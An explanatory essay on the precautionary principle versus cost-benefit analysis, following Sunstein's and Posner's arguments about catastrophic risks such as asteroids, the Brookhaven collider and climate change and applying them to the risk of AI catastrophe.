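# Precaution or cost-benefit analysis: Sunstein, Posner and the risk of AI catastrophe

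## The precautionary principle, cost-benefit analysis and the objection in "Laws of Fear"

Governments often have to decide what to do about a harm that may never happen. They face this problem with new medicines, nuclear power and climate change, and now with artificial intelligence (AI), since some researchers believe that advanced AI could end civilisation. Lawyers and economists have developed two main ways of deciding. Under the precautionary principle, lack of proof of harm is no reason to withhold protection. Cost-benefit analysis compares a measure's costs with its benefits, each expressed in money and weighted by its probability. The American legal scholars Richard Posner and Cass Sunstein have written at length about which approach suits catastrophes. Posner helped to found the economic analysis of law, and Sunstein has spent much of his career on how governments regulate danger.

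Suppose some experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and others put it at 20%. Someone who holds a strict form of the precautionary principle would say that a government need not settle who is right before it acts, because both numbers are above zero. A cost-benefit analyst would say that it depends on the proposed measure. A cheap safeguard might be worth having at 1%, while a long halt to development might be worth its cost only at 20%, or not even then.

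### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has roots in German environmental policy of the 1970s. It has since spread widely, and Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, put the number of definitions at twenty or more, not all compatible. In a weak version, the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse them from taking cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Environmentalists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 adopted a stronger version, which drops the condition that the damage be serious or irreversible and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Delegates to a European conference on the seas went further still, declaring that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety is enough to stop the activity.

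In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) criticized the strong version of the principle. He defined it as a demand for regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. His definition included a minimal test of scientific plausibility, so one person's unsupported alarm would not count. He did not object to the weak version, which he called a truism, but a useful one because some people do want certainty before they spend anything. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure of the problem.

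Under the weak version, a legislator could not justify inaction on AI by saying that the danger is unproven. The strong version would require a developer to show that a new system is safe before building it.

### Pricing a harm and fearing the worst

Cost-benefit analysis starts from the expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million, so a measure that eliminated the risk would be worth up to that much. If the chance were 20%, the measure would be worth up to $200 million.

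When the harm includes deaths, analysts need a figure for those as well. They use the value of a statistical life: the sum people will pay to remove a small risk of death, divided by that risk. Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, gives the example of people who will pay $60 to be rid of a 1 in 100,000 risk:

$60 ÷ (1/100,000) = $6,000,000

If 100,000 people each face that risk, on average one of them will die of it, and together they would pay $6 million to prevent that death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a figure of $6.1 million at the time, based mostly on studies of how much money people accept for taking risks at work and as consumers. The figure is a price for small risks, and nobody who uses it supposes that a person would agree to die for $6 million.

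Cost-benefit analysis does not always give a clear answer. When the EPA proposed to cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, the expected cost was more than $200 million a year. Sunstein found that the evidence supported estimates from about five lives saved each year to more than a hundred. At $6 million a life, the annual benefits could be about $30 million, far below the cost, or more than $600 million, far above it. In *Cass Sunstein’s Cost-Benefit Lite*, a 2004 review of two of his earlier books, Sinden pointed out that Sunstein's own case study of the rule put the benefits anywhere between $13 million and $3.4 billion. She argued that such imprecise numbers favour whoever can hire the best-credentialed economist. Sunstein thinks that even a wide range constrains the argument, which seems fair when regulators can at least state the range.

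With AI, governments may be unable to assign a probability to catastrophe. Since Frank Knight in 1921, economists have distinguished risk, where both the outcomes and their probabilities can be stated, from Knightian uncertainty, where the outcomes can be named but no probabilities can be assigned. A government faces a disagreement about a risk if good evidence supports the experts' estimates of 1% and 20%, but it may face uncertainty if both numbers are guesses. In that case it has no probability with which to calculate an expected loss.

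One rule for such cases is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires no probabilities. Even when the probabilities are known, it can select a different option from the one with the lowest expected loss, as an example from Sunstein shows.

| Option | Outcome with 99% probability | Outcome with 1% probability | Worst outcome | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
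| Pay for protection | Lose $20 | Lose $20 | Lose $20 | $20.00 |
| Run the risk | Lose nothing | Lose $1,980 | Lose $1,980 | $19.80 |

The gamble is better by 20 cents in expected value, but maximin requires taking the sure loss of $20. Sunstein notes that most people would happily take the sure loss, as they do when they buy insurance.

If the chance of the large loss rises from 1% to 20%, the expected loss from running the risk rises to $396, and paying the $20 is the better choice under both rules. Under expected value, paying is better once the probability exceeds a threshold of just over 1% (20 ÷ 1,980), so whether the true figure is 5% or 20% doesn't affect the choice. Under maximin, paying is better at any probability above zero.

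### Two arguments for precaution

The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling object to pricing lives at all. *Pricing the Priceless* (Heinzerling and Ackerman 2002) called cost-benefit analysis a "deeply flawed method" that repeatedly gives misleading results. Their later book, *Priceless*, developed the case, and Sunstein reviewed it at length. They argue that wage studies assume workers know the dangers of their jobs and are free to go elsewhere, when often neither is true. Some studies have found that non-union workers receive little or no extra pay for danger, and that African-Americans receive much less than white workers. A regulator who took those figures literally would value some lives at almost nothing. Wage studies also leave out what people would pay to protect someone else, such as a child.

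They also object to discounting, which counts future gains for less than present ones. At the 7% annual rate that US agencies long used, preventing 1,000 cancer deaths twenty years from now counts the same as preventing about 260 today, and a life saved a century from now counts for less than 1/800 of a life saved today. Ackerman and Heinzerling answer that lives cannot sit in a bank and earn interest. They want regulators to look at the worst case and, if it is extremely bad, to guard against it even if the money turns out to be wasted. They say the United States was right to do this with its military spending in the Cold War.

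Sunstein concedes much of this, including that people are citizens as well as consumers and that poor people should not lose protection because they cannot pay much for it. He defends willingness to pay more narrowly than its critics suggest. If the people who benefit from a rule also bear its cost, for example through their water bills, charging them $100 to remove a risk that they would pay only $60 to remove leaves them worse off by their own judgement. He thinks the question is much harder when other people bear much of the cost. Rules on AI would probably be among the harder cases, because developers would pay first and the rules would protect everyone, including people not yet born.

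One can accept cost-benefit analysis for ordinary harms and still reject it for total ones. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, confine precaution to what they call ruin, which is systemic harm that allows no recovery, such as human extinction. A gambler who has lost his whole fortune cannot bet again, however good the odds in the next round.

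Part of their argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate when they are repeated. Suppose a society accepts a gamble with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin. It will almost certainly survive, and if the gamble looked reasonable once, it will look reasonable again. But the chance of surviving *n* such gambles is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The chance of ruin is about 63% after 10,000 gambles and over 99% after 50,000. They conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

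The other part concerns the size of the loss, which Taleb and colleagues measure by how long it lasts as well as how bad it is. A harm that lasts forever therefore counts as infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, which no ordinary gain can outweigh. On this reasoning, a government does not need to decide whether the probability is 1% or 20%. Doubt about the scientific models is a further reason for caution, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

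They do not apply the principle to everything dangerous. They exclude nuclear power in small quantities, because its accidents are local and well studied, but include genetically modified crops, because such crops spread and nobody can recall them. Critics at the Parrott Lab, a crop-science group at the University of Georgia, replied that the crop scenario ignores biology. The dispute matters for the general argument too, because if only genuine risks of ruin count, somebody has to judge which ones are genuine, and that is a judgement about probability.

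The mathematics also has limits. The repetition argument assumes that the gamble stays roughly as dangerous each time. If engineers learn from each round and the chance of ruin falls fast enough, the total chance over all rounds can stay well below certainty. Treating ruin as an infinite loss creates another problem when refusing the gamble also carries some chance of ruin. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, so expected loss cannot be used to rank them.

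### Why the strong principle forbids everything

Sunstein found a form of that difficulty in ordinary regulation. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) argued that the strong principle is "literally incoherent" because every choice open to a government carries some risk. The principle requires regulators to prevent whatever might do serious harm, but regulation might do serious harm too. It can take away benefits. A government that insists on long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but it also lets some patients die while they wait for good ones. Regulation can also replace one danger with another. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and manufacturers that give up asbestos turn to substitutes, some of which also cause cancer.

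Even the expense of regulation may cause deaths, since people with less money tend to have worse health. Sunstein cites, without endorsing it, an estimate that society loses one life for every $7.25 million that regulation costs. A $200 million rule might then lead to close to thirty deaths. The strong principle requires only that these harms be possible, not that they be likely, so it forbids the regulation. It forbids leaving the activity alone for the same reason, so no option satisfies it.

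Sunstein still supports some regulation. In the same book he calls for significant steps against global warming and far more aggressive ones against smoking. He objects that the precautionary principle cannot separate good rules from bad ones, so people with very different aims can invoke it. He notes that President George W. Bush defended the 2003 invasion of Iraq by warning against waiting until threats had fully materialised, much as environmentalists argue about the climate.

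The argument largely carries over to AI. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, points out that rules to hold back AI would also hold back its contribution to vaccine development and protein modelling. It doubts that anyone can use the precautionary principle to determine which loss would be worse.

Yet many officials believe that the principle guides them. Sunstein (2005) explains this belief in *Behind the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of the same book, by arguing that people can apply the principle only while wearing "blinders", which come from known habits of mind. People judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, which is why air crashes frighten them more than heat waves do. They focus on the worst case and forget to ask how likely it is. They feel the loss of something they have more keenly than the loss of something they might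 have had, so they give more weight to a new drug's side effects than to its cures. They also tend to trust nature over technology, and to forget that changing one part of a system affects other parts.

Sunstein finds some support for this in the history of mobile phones. British newspapers in the 1990s spread the fear that phones and masts damaged health, and some local councils tried to ban the masts, but no large-scale controls followed. Finland, which had the highest proportion of users in the world and depended heavily on Nokia, had no noticeable scare. He infers that people weigh costs against benefits without prompting when they can see what a precaution would cost them. That may be right, but the evidence against the phones was also weak, and the Finns may have judged it correctly.

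### How far the objection reaches

The usual reply is that Sunstein has refuted a position that few people hold. The Rio text refers to cost-effective measures. The European Commission, which formally adopted the principle in 2000, wanted precautions to be proportionate and told officials to examine the costs and benefits of both acting and failing to act. Sunstein himself calls the Commission's guidance generally sensible, which supports the reply, but he adds that the principle loses most of what made it distinctive once its defenders weigh one danger against another. The strong version does have support, however. The Wingspread text comes close to it, and Sachs (2011) defends it openly, arguing that it gives practical guidance for repairing the US law on industrial chemicals.

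A footnote in Sunstein's review essay may matter more for AI. He grants that when the harm in question is extinction, taking precautions is unlikely to carry an equally serious risk. If that is true of AI, the paralysis argument is much weaker. People would die if new medicines were delayed, but that loss would be far smaller than the loss of everyone. A precautionary principle limited to extinction could then guide a government's decisions. An opponent would have to argue that going without advanced AI also raises the chance of extinction, perhaps through a pandemic that AI could have helped to stop. Sunstein allows a limited principle of this sort, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for catastrophic harms whose probabilities nobody can assign.

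Posner also rejects the precautionary principle, mainly because he finds it too vague. Sunstein quotes the word "sponginess" from Posner's book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Posner thinks that once supporters temper the principle enough to make it usable, they are doing cost-benefit analysis with some extra aversion to the dangers that worry them most.

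## Posner's case for pricing catastrophe

Posner thinks governments spend too little on disasters that are very unlikely and very large. After his book came out, he often used the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 as an example. If a wave that kills 250,000 people comes once a century, it kills 2,500 people a year on average. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006) explains that a government has to compare a year's cost with a year's expected loss, not with the whole toll of the disaster. In *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008), a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Posner argued that sirens, broadcast warnings and teaching people what a suddenly retreating sea means would probably have cost less than the losses they prevented, while moving people away from the coast would mostly have cost more.

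Posner attributes the missing warning system mostly to incentives. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has slightly under a 10% chance of striking within ten years, so a politician who will leave office before then will probably never answer for ignoring it. Officials can attend to only so many dangers, and small countries hope that large ones will pay. Voters don't correct this. At Resources for the Future's 2005 seminar *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Posner spoke of an "imagination cost": most people find hazards such as killer asteroids too weird to take seriously. In *Anti-Prognostication*, a review of the book, Stone (2005) highlights Posner's point that many people have also heard too many false prophecies of doom.

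Posner proposes putting numbers on these risks, even rough ones. Serious protection against most catastrophes would be very expensive, and he thinks it would be mad to buy it without some estimate of what it achieves, though he does not want cost-benefit analysis to make the decision. A government that declines to estimate the probability of a catastrophe still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and Posner found a way to infer a probability from that budget.

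### The probability implied by a budget

If a government spent exactly the expected loss from a catastrophe on prevention each year, its spending (C) would equal the yearly probability (P) times the loss (L). Inverse cost-benefit analysis takes the actual spending and solves for the probability:

P = C ÷ L

A government that spends $1 billion a year to prevent a $100 billion disaster is acting as if the chance were 1% a year. If independent estimates of the chance are much higher, it may be spending too little.

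Posner applied this to a biological attack that kills 100 million Americans. At $7 million a life, the deaths would cost $700 trillion, which he raised to $1 quadrillion to cover the other damage. The US government was spending about $2 billion a year on prevention, which implies a yearly chance of such an attack of 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the chance was higher, though he did not say what it was.

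Asteroids are a better test, because astronomers can estimate how often they strike. For an impact that kills everyone, Posner took the world's 6 billion people, doubled the number to allow for future lives, and valued each life at $50,000:

6 billion × 2 × $50,000 = $600 trillion

The US space agency, NASA, was spending about $4 million a year on mapping dangerous asteroids:

$4 million ÷ $600 trillion = about 1 in 150 million

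In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Posner put the actual yearly chance of a collision with a ten-kilometre asteroid at about 1 in 75 million. By this test, the budget was roughly right.

The result is different for a smaller asteroid, about two kilometres across, that kills 1.5 billion people. Posner valued those lives at $2 million each, for a loss of $3 quadrillion. The same $4 million implies a chance of 1 in 750 million, but the estimate he used was 1 in 250,000, about 3,000 times higher, which gives an expected loss of $12 billion a year. Even if these figures are wrong by a factor of a hundred, they support more spending.

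### A lower value for lives at very small risk

Oddly, Posner sets the cost of a quarter of humanity dying at five times the cost of everyone dying, because he cuts the value of a statistical life roughly a hundredfold when the risk falls below one in a million.

Posner's first reason is that the wage studies cover risks between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, so they don't show what people would pay to avoid much smaller ones. His second is that people tend to ignore tiny risks altogether. He adds that someone who accepts $7,000 to run a 1 in 1,000 risk of death would want far more than 167 times as much to play Russian roulette, although the risk is only 167 times greater. If the price people put on a risk is not proportional to its size when the risk is large, Posner reasons, it may not be proportional when the risk is tiny either.

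In *The Big One*, a long review of the book, Parson (2007) found none of this persuasive. People will already pay less to remove a smaller risk. At $7 million a life, a person would pay $7 to remove a one-in-a-million risk and 70 cents to remove a one-in-ten-million risk. Posner's cut reduces the 70 cents to half a cent. Parson adds that people often exaggerate small risks that are unfamiliar or dreadful, and that consistent models of choice give a constant value of life for all risks below about 1 in 1,000.

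In Posner's defence, he meant the low figure to be conservative. If a government is spending too little even at that value per life, it is certainly spending too little at a higher one. The reduction in the value of a life would also not apply to AI if the chance of catastrophe were anywhere near 1%.

Doubling the population to account for future generations is just as rough. Posner saw that ordinary discounting would give distant generations almost no weight. Yet if every person who might live before the Sun destroys the Earth counted equally, the living would have to give up nearly everything for them. Posner suggested thinking of a discount rate as a time horizon. One dollar a year forever, discounted at 4%, is worth $25 today, the same as one dollar a year for 25 years without discounting. At 1%, the horizon is 100 years. Parson notes that Posner then makes no use of the idea.

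### The Brookhaven collider

Posner's fullest calculation concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which began running at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000. Physicists there smash gold nuclei together to study the early universe. A few people worried that a collision might create a strangelet, a compressed clump of quarks that could convert all the matter it touched into more strange matter and shrink the Earth to a dense sphere about 100 metres across. Nobody has observed stable strange matter, and most physicists regard the scenario as practically impossible.

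The collider passes a cost-benefit test if the danger is ignored. Construction cost $600 million, and ten years of running costs at $130 million a year come to $1.1 billion when discounted at 3%. The total cost is therefore $1.7 billion. Posner guessed that the research was worth $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion over the decade at the same discount rate, which leaves a net benefit of $400 million.

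He then assumed a 1 in 10 million chance each year of destroying the Earth. With extinction priced at $600 trillion, the expected loss is $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the ten years. This turns the $400 million gain into a $100 million loss. The result changes greatly with the assumed probability.

| Yearly chance of destroying the Earth | Expected loss over ten years | Net benefit |
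|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | $400 million |
| 1 in 500 million | $10 million | $390 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $500 million | −$100 million |
| 1 in 500,000 | $10 billion | About −$10 billion |

The answer changes at about 1 in 12 million. Posner's 1 in 10 million was a guess between two published figures. Scientists at CERN, the European physics laboratory, had put the chance at no more than about 1 in 500 million a year, and the Brookhaven team had suggested 1 in 5 million in a draft. Parson reports that the Brookhaven team later revised its figure to 1 in 500,000. The teams' figures were upper limits, based partly on the Moon's survival under billions of years of cosmic rays, so the true probability could be far lower or zero.

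Hemel reports in *The End of the World As We Know It?* that Harvard physicists called the risk effectively zero, since nature constantly produces more violent collisions. Posner had anticipated this objection and argued that a cosmic ray scatters the nuclei it hits on the Moon, so they are less likely to clump together than nuclei that meet head-on in a collider.

The other inputs are no more certain. Parson points out that a more usual value of life would multiply the loss by 40 to 100. At the top of that range, the collider fails the cost-benefit test even if the probability of disaster is 1 in 500 million. If the research is worth $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the project only breaks even before counting the strangelet risk. The $600 million construction cost had already been spent when Posner wrote, so a government deciding whether to close the collider should ignore it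 and compare $120 million a year in benefits, after running costs, with a $60 million expected loss. On that basis, the collider should stay open even at Posner's own probability.

Posner admitted that his figures were "arbitrary". Rosen (2004), in *Risky Business*, asked what purpose the elaborate calculations then served. Posner's best answer, which Rosen himself reports, is that an analyst could avoid putting a price on extinction and simply tell Congress that closing the collider would remove a 1 in 10 million chance of destroying the world, at a cost of $2.1 billion in lost benefits. Congress would still have to rely on a doubtful probability, but it could weigh the reduction in risk against the lost benefits.

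### Wealth, caution and superintelligent machines

Posner rejects the precautionary principle but proposes what he calls a "modest version" of it. He argues that people in rich countries gain little from becoming richer, because happiness is only weakly linked to wealth and rich people spend much of their extra money competing for status. They also have long, healthy lives to lose. So an activity that would increase both their consumption and the risk of catastrophe is unlikely to be worth it.

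Parson thinks this may well be right, but finds it almost as vague as the principle Posner dismissed, because Posner never says how much weight it should carry or when he is using it. For AI, the idea would matter a good deal if the main benefit were more wealth for rich countries, but less if AI produced new medicines or helped people who are still poor.

Posner briefly considered dangerous AI in the 2004 book. He wrote that superintelligent robots "may kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". According to Stone, he compared them to genetically modified salmon that drive out the native kind, and suggested that after several generations robots might be able to defeat any nation in a war. He thought the obstacle was software more than hardware. Parson says that Posner set such machines aside because they would need decades of scientific advance, and so he never priced the risk as he did for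 asteroids and the collider. Among early readers, Stone thought he overestimated how hard the software would be to write, and Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, was disappointed that AI got so little attention. By late 2026, the premise that such machines need decades of scientific advance no longer justifies setting the risk aside, since AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics and do a growing share of AI research, and some leading researchers expect human-level AI within a few years.

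### Parson's objections

Parson's main technical objection is that inverse cost-benefit analysis compares totals, when a government needs to know what the next dollar will achieve. Suppose that spending reduces the probability of a catastrophe according to P = k × C⁻ᵃ, where k is a constant and *a* measures how well the spending works. If *a* is 0.5, an extra 1% of spending cuts the probability by about 0.5%. The government should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss, which happens when:

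C ÷ L = a × P

Posner's formula gives the right budget only if *a* equals 1. If *a* is 0.1, the government should spend a tenth of the remaining expected loss. If no spending would reduce the danger, it should spend nothing, however large the loss.

Posner knew this, and in his later chapter he called the result "just a clue". He imagined a government that spends $1 billion to reduce an expected loss from $10 billion to $500 million. Spending another $1 billion to remove the last $500 million would be a waste. Parson tolerates the method for rough comparisons between numbers that are very far apart.

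Which spending to count is not always clear, either. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* objected that Posner's figure of $2 billion for biodefence left out intelligence work, military operations and medical research. The magazine guessed that including them would raise the implied chance of a huge attack from 1 in 500,000 to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, which is much harder to call too low. In *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised the more basic question of how Posner can know that governments are doing too little about a risk if nobody knows how large it is. The implied probability is useful only when compared with an independent estimate. Astronomers can supply one for asteroids, but nobody has a well-founded one for bioterrorism.

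Even when cost-benefit analysis shows that a government should do more, it doesn't show what to do or how much. For asteroids this is a fairly ordinary problem, since officials can compare the price of telescopes with what the telescopes would find. Parson thinks the method suits asteroids and climate change, where the remedy is mostly public spending and regulation, but he doubts that it suits the collider or bioterrorism. The only evident way to remove the collider risk is to stop or restrict a branch of science. Protection against engineered diseases may require wider police powers and limits on who can do research and what they can publish. Parson does not believe that adding up what individuals would pay can settle how much a society values knowledge or liberty. He notes that Posner doesn't try, and instead drops his method on bioterrorism and argues that civil libertarians exaggerate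 the harm. AI policy would involve both kinds of remedy, such as funding safety research, which resembles buying telescopes, and banning the training of larger systems, which resembles closing the collider.

Parson still accepts Posner's broadest claims, that the dangers are real, that they get too little attention and that there is a good case for doing more. The asteroid calculation holds up best, because the probabilities rest on evidence and the gap is enormous. The collider calculation is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for deciding whether to shut the collider down.

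Posner concedes that nobody can assign a probability to sudden, catastrophic warming, yet he favours a tax on emissions now. Part of his argument is that a small early measure can make a later one cheaper. In a simplified form of his example, there is a 70% chance that the world will need $500 billion of emission controls in ten years, so the expected cost of waiting is $350 billion. A $100 billion measure today that halved the later bill would save $175 billion on average, so it would be worth buying. For sudden warming, where he has no figure like the 70%, Posner relies on risk aversion and calls early limits an attractive insurance policy, without working out how much insurance to buy. Sunstein, who reviewed the book, proposes a different rule for such cases.

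## Sunstein's case for maximin under limited conditions

In a 2004 review of Posner's book, Sunstein derived the Anti-Catastrophe Principle from arguments like the one about sudden warming. It allows governments to take special care to avoid the worst case when they cannot tell how likely it is. Sunstein would still compare costs and benefits for ordinary harms and for catastrophes whose frequency scientists can estimate, such as asteroid strikes.

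In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein renamed his principle the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle and gave three reasons for it. People often fail to see how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians put off precautions whose benefits will come only after they have left office, as Posner had said of tsunamis. And sometimes the probabilities are unknown. Only the last is a reason to depart from cost-benefit analysis, since the first two are reasons to do the analysis properly.

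Sunstein supports government use of the maximin rule only under limited conditions. In the article *Maximin* (2020), he describes the rule as in general a "terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to leave people worse off, but he allows four exceptions. His book *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) argues, according to its published summary, that maximin "may be necessary" when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate.

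| Situation | Does ordinary cost-benefit analysis already support action? |
|---|---|
| The worst case is very bad and not improbable | It may, because the expected loss is large |
| The worst case is highly improbable but extremely bad | It may, for the same reason |
| The distribution has a "fat tail", so that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones | It may, if analysts know the shape of the tail |
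| Nobody can assign probabilities (Knightian uncertainty) | No, because there is no expected loss to calculate |

The first two are ordinary cost-benefit cases. Posner prices extinction at $600 trillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $600 million. A government could justify spending up to that sum to remove the risk without relying on maximin.

Fat tails are harder to deal with. Extreme outcomes are vanishingly rare on a bell curve, as very tall people are, but more common in a distribution with fat tails, such as changes in stock prices. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, notes that the largest monthly rise in the American S&P 500 index between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, while a bell curve with the same average and spread would have produced a maximum of about 16%. The climate may be similar. Scientists put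 about a 5% chance on more than five degrees of warming if carbon dioxide doubles, but the economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that nobody knows how that 5% is spread across higher temperatures. On a bell curve there is almost no chance of more than about six degrees, but with a fat tail the chance of more than ten degrees could exceed 1%.

A regulator could still calculate an expected loss if they knew the shape of the tail, but without that knowledge they are close to Knightian uncertainty, so Sunstein says that the third and fourth situations may combine. Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, a fat enough tail makes the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should spend nearly all its income on prevention. Phillips-Robins replies that extinction limits the possible loss, but admits that the answer then depends heavily on the price the analyst puts on extinction.

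### The conditions of Rawls and Gardiner

For the fourth situation Sunstein relies on the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He thought that maximin was a sensible rule for them because three conditions held:

1. They have no reliable probabilities.
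2. They care little about anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin secures.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls recommended maximin only as a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and he thought it worked best when all three conditions held to the highest degree.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for environmental policy. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) recounts Gardiner's example of a choice between two gambles. In the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the second, you receive $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, the second gamble seems plainly better, since an extra $50 is not worth the possibility of being shot. If you knew that the $100 was 99.99999% likely, you might choose the first.

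Gardiner also required that the threat be realistic, since otherwise anyone could demand precautions by inventing a disaster. He thought climate change met all the conditions, because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He said much the same of genetically modified crops, and the social theorist Jon Elster had earlier applied maximin to nuclear power. Sunstein says that the crops and the reactors now look badly out of date as examples. He takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies, but he keeps the general idea.

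*There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, argues that precaution has no single central rule. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation and claims that together they match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. If that is right, maximin is one cautious practice among several. Sunstein could accept this, since he too treats maximin as useful only in some circumstances.

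### What avoiding the worst case costs

Sunstein's main difficulty is with the second condition. If people care very little about what they give up, they should obviously avoid the catastrophe. Anyone would pay $1 to remove a danger of unknown probability that might destroy everything. The rule is correct in such cases but close to trivial, because governments seldom argue about precautions that cost almost nothing.

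The dispute is about expensive precautions. Sunstein thinks that a country applying maximin to climate change would have to cut emissions so fast that energy prices would rise steeply, probably causing unemployment and poverty. A government that applied it to every possible pandemic might have to keep people at home indefinitely. Sunstein finds it implausible that people do, or should, care little about such losses, and he disagrees with Gardiner on this point about climate change. So a defender of maximin has to drop the second condition, that people care little about what they give up, and then needs some other reason for accepting a large and certain loss.

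Sunstein instead asks two questions, which he takes from Elster. How bad is the worst case compared with the other bad outcomes, and what is lost by avoiding it? He illustrates them with two options whose outcomes have unknown probabilities. The first option's outcomes range from −5 to 10, and the second's from −6 to 15. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is better. Whether that is sensible depends on what the numbers stand for. There is little reason to follow the rule if −5 is hardly better than −6 and 15 is much better than 10, but there is good reason to follow it if the gap between −5 and −6 is the difference between life and death.

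Some arithmetic makes the point sharper. Suppose the numbers measure everything that matters, and the worst outcome has the same probability, *p*, under both options. The second option is better on average when the extra 5 it offers in good times outweighs the extra 1 it costs in bad times:

5 × (1 − p) > 1 × p

This holds whenever *p* is below five-sixths, or about 83%. If the second option's worst outcome is −1,000 instead of −6, that option is 995 worse than the first in bad times, and it is the better choice only when *p* is below 0.5%. Someone could reject maximin in the first case with almost no knowledge of the probability. In the second, someone who could say only that disaster was a realistic possibility would have good reason to play safe.

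Sunstein calls his approach a rough form of cost-benefit analysis that works without probabilities. Officials must instead be able to say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. He doubts that they always can, for example when they compare a catastrophic pandemic with the harm done by enormous spending to control it. The arithmetic also suggests that the approach still depends partly on probabilities, because judging a gain too small to justify a danger implies a view about how unlikely the danger would have to be for the gain to be worth it.

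The same questions can favour taking a risk. Sunstein imagines a new technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin would lead a government to ban it, because the worst outcome of a ban is zero. Sunstein suggests that officials might instead use maximax, which means choosing the option with the best possible outcome. In the 2020 article he had already warned against regulating away "miracles", small or unknown chances of extraordinary gains, which he described as a possible mirror image of worst cases.

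### Whether uncertainty is real

Economists had attacked Rawls's use of maximin, arguing that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow it. Sunstein illustrates their objection with a choice between two options. One offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of something terrible. The other offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second, which seems absurd.

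Sunstein replies that the example includes probabilities, while the rule is meant for cases in which nobody can assign them. Phillips-Robins similarly objects that the rule would make a regulator reject a life-saving heart drug because of a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious danger, and the same reply applies. Sunstein concedes part of the objection. If officials know only that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, strict maximin could still require them to eliminate it at any price.

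This defence depends on there being cases where we cannot assign probabilities, and some economists think there are none. Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty because we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. A commuter who says that nobody could know the chance of an attack on the subway tomorrow, but still takes the train, must think the chance is very small.

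Phillips-Robins develops this into an argument that Knightian uncertainty is incoherent in practical policymaking. The argument rests partly on the Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if war breaks out this year, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay $1 whatever happens. To avoid such losses, a person has to hold probabilities that add up properly. Critics find it far-fetched that a rational person must accept one side of every bet. Phillips-Robins answers that even people who can decline a bet cannot avoid making decisions. A policymaker who does nothing about the climate has in effect bet that doing something would have been worse.

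Sunstein agrees that people's choices reveal probabilities of a sort, but he and Elster argue that being able to extract a probability from someone does not make it rational to rely on it. Sunstein says the choices of his two Labradors also reveal probabilities, since they decide every day how to treat cars and strangers, but it doesn't follow that the dogs know the odds. Elster gives the example of a political scientist pressed for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. The political scientist could produce a number, but nobody would think of acting on it.

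They seem to be right on this point. A minister who bans a technology because of maximin behaves as if disaster were fairly likely, but we infer that probability from the ban, so it cannot be a reason for the ban. Likewise, the probabilities that Posner inferred from budgets cannot justify those budgets. The Dutch book argument doesn't justify these probabilities either. It shows that some sets of bets lose whatever happens. Phillips-Robins extends it by saying that reality will "make a book against" policymakers who choose wrongly, but someone whose probabilities are perfectly consistent can also choose wrongly, because consistent probabilities can still be inaccurate.

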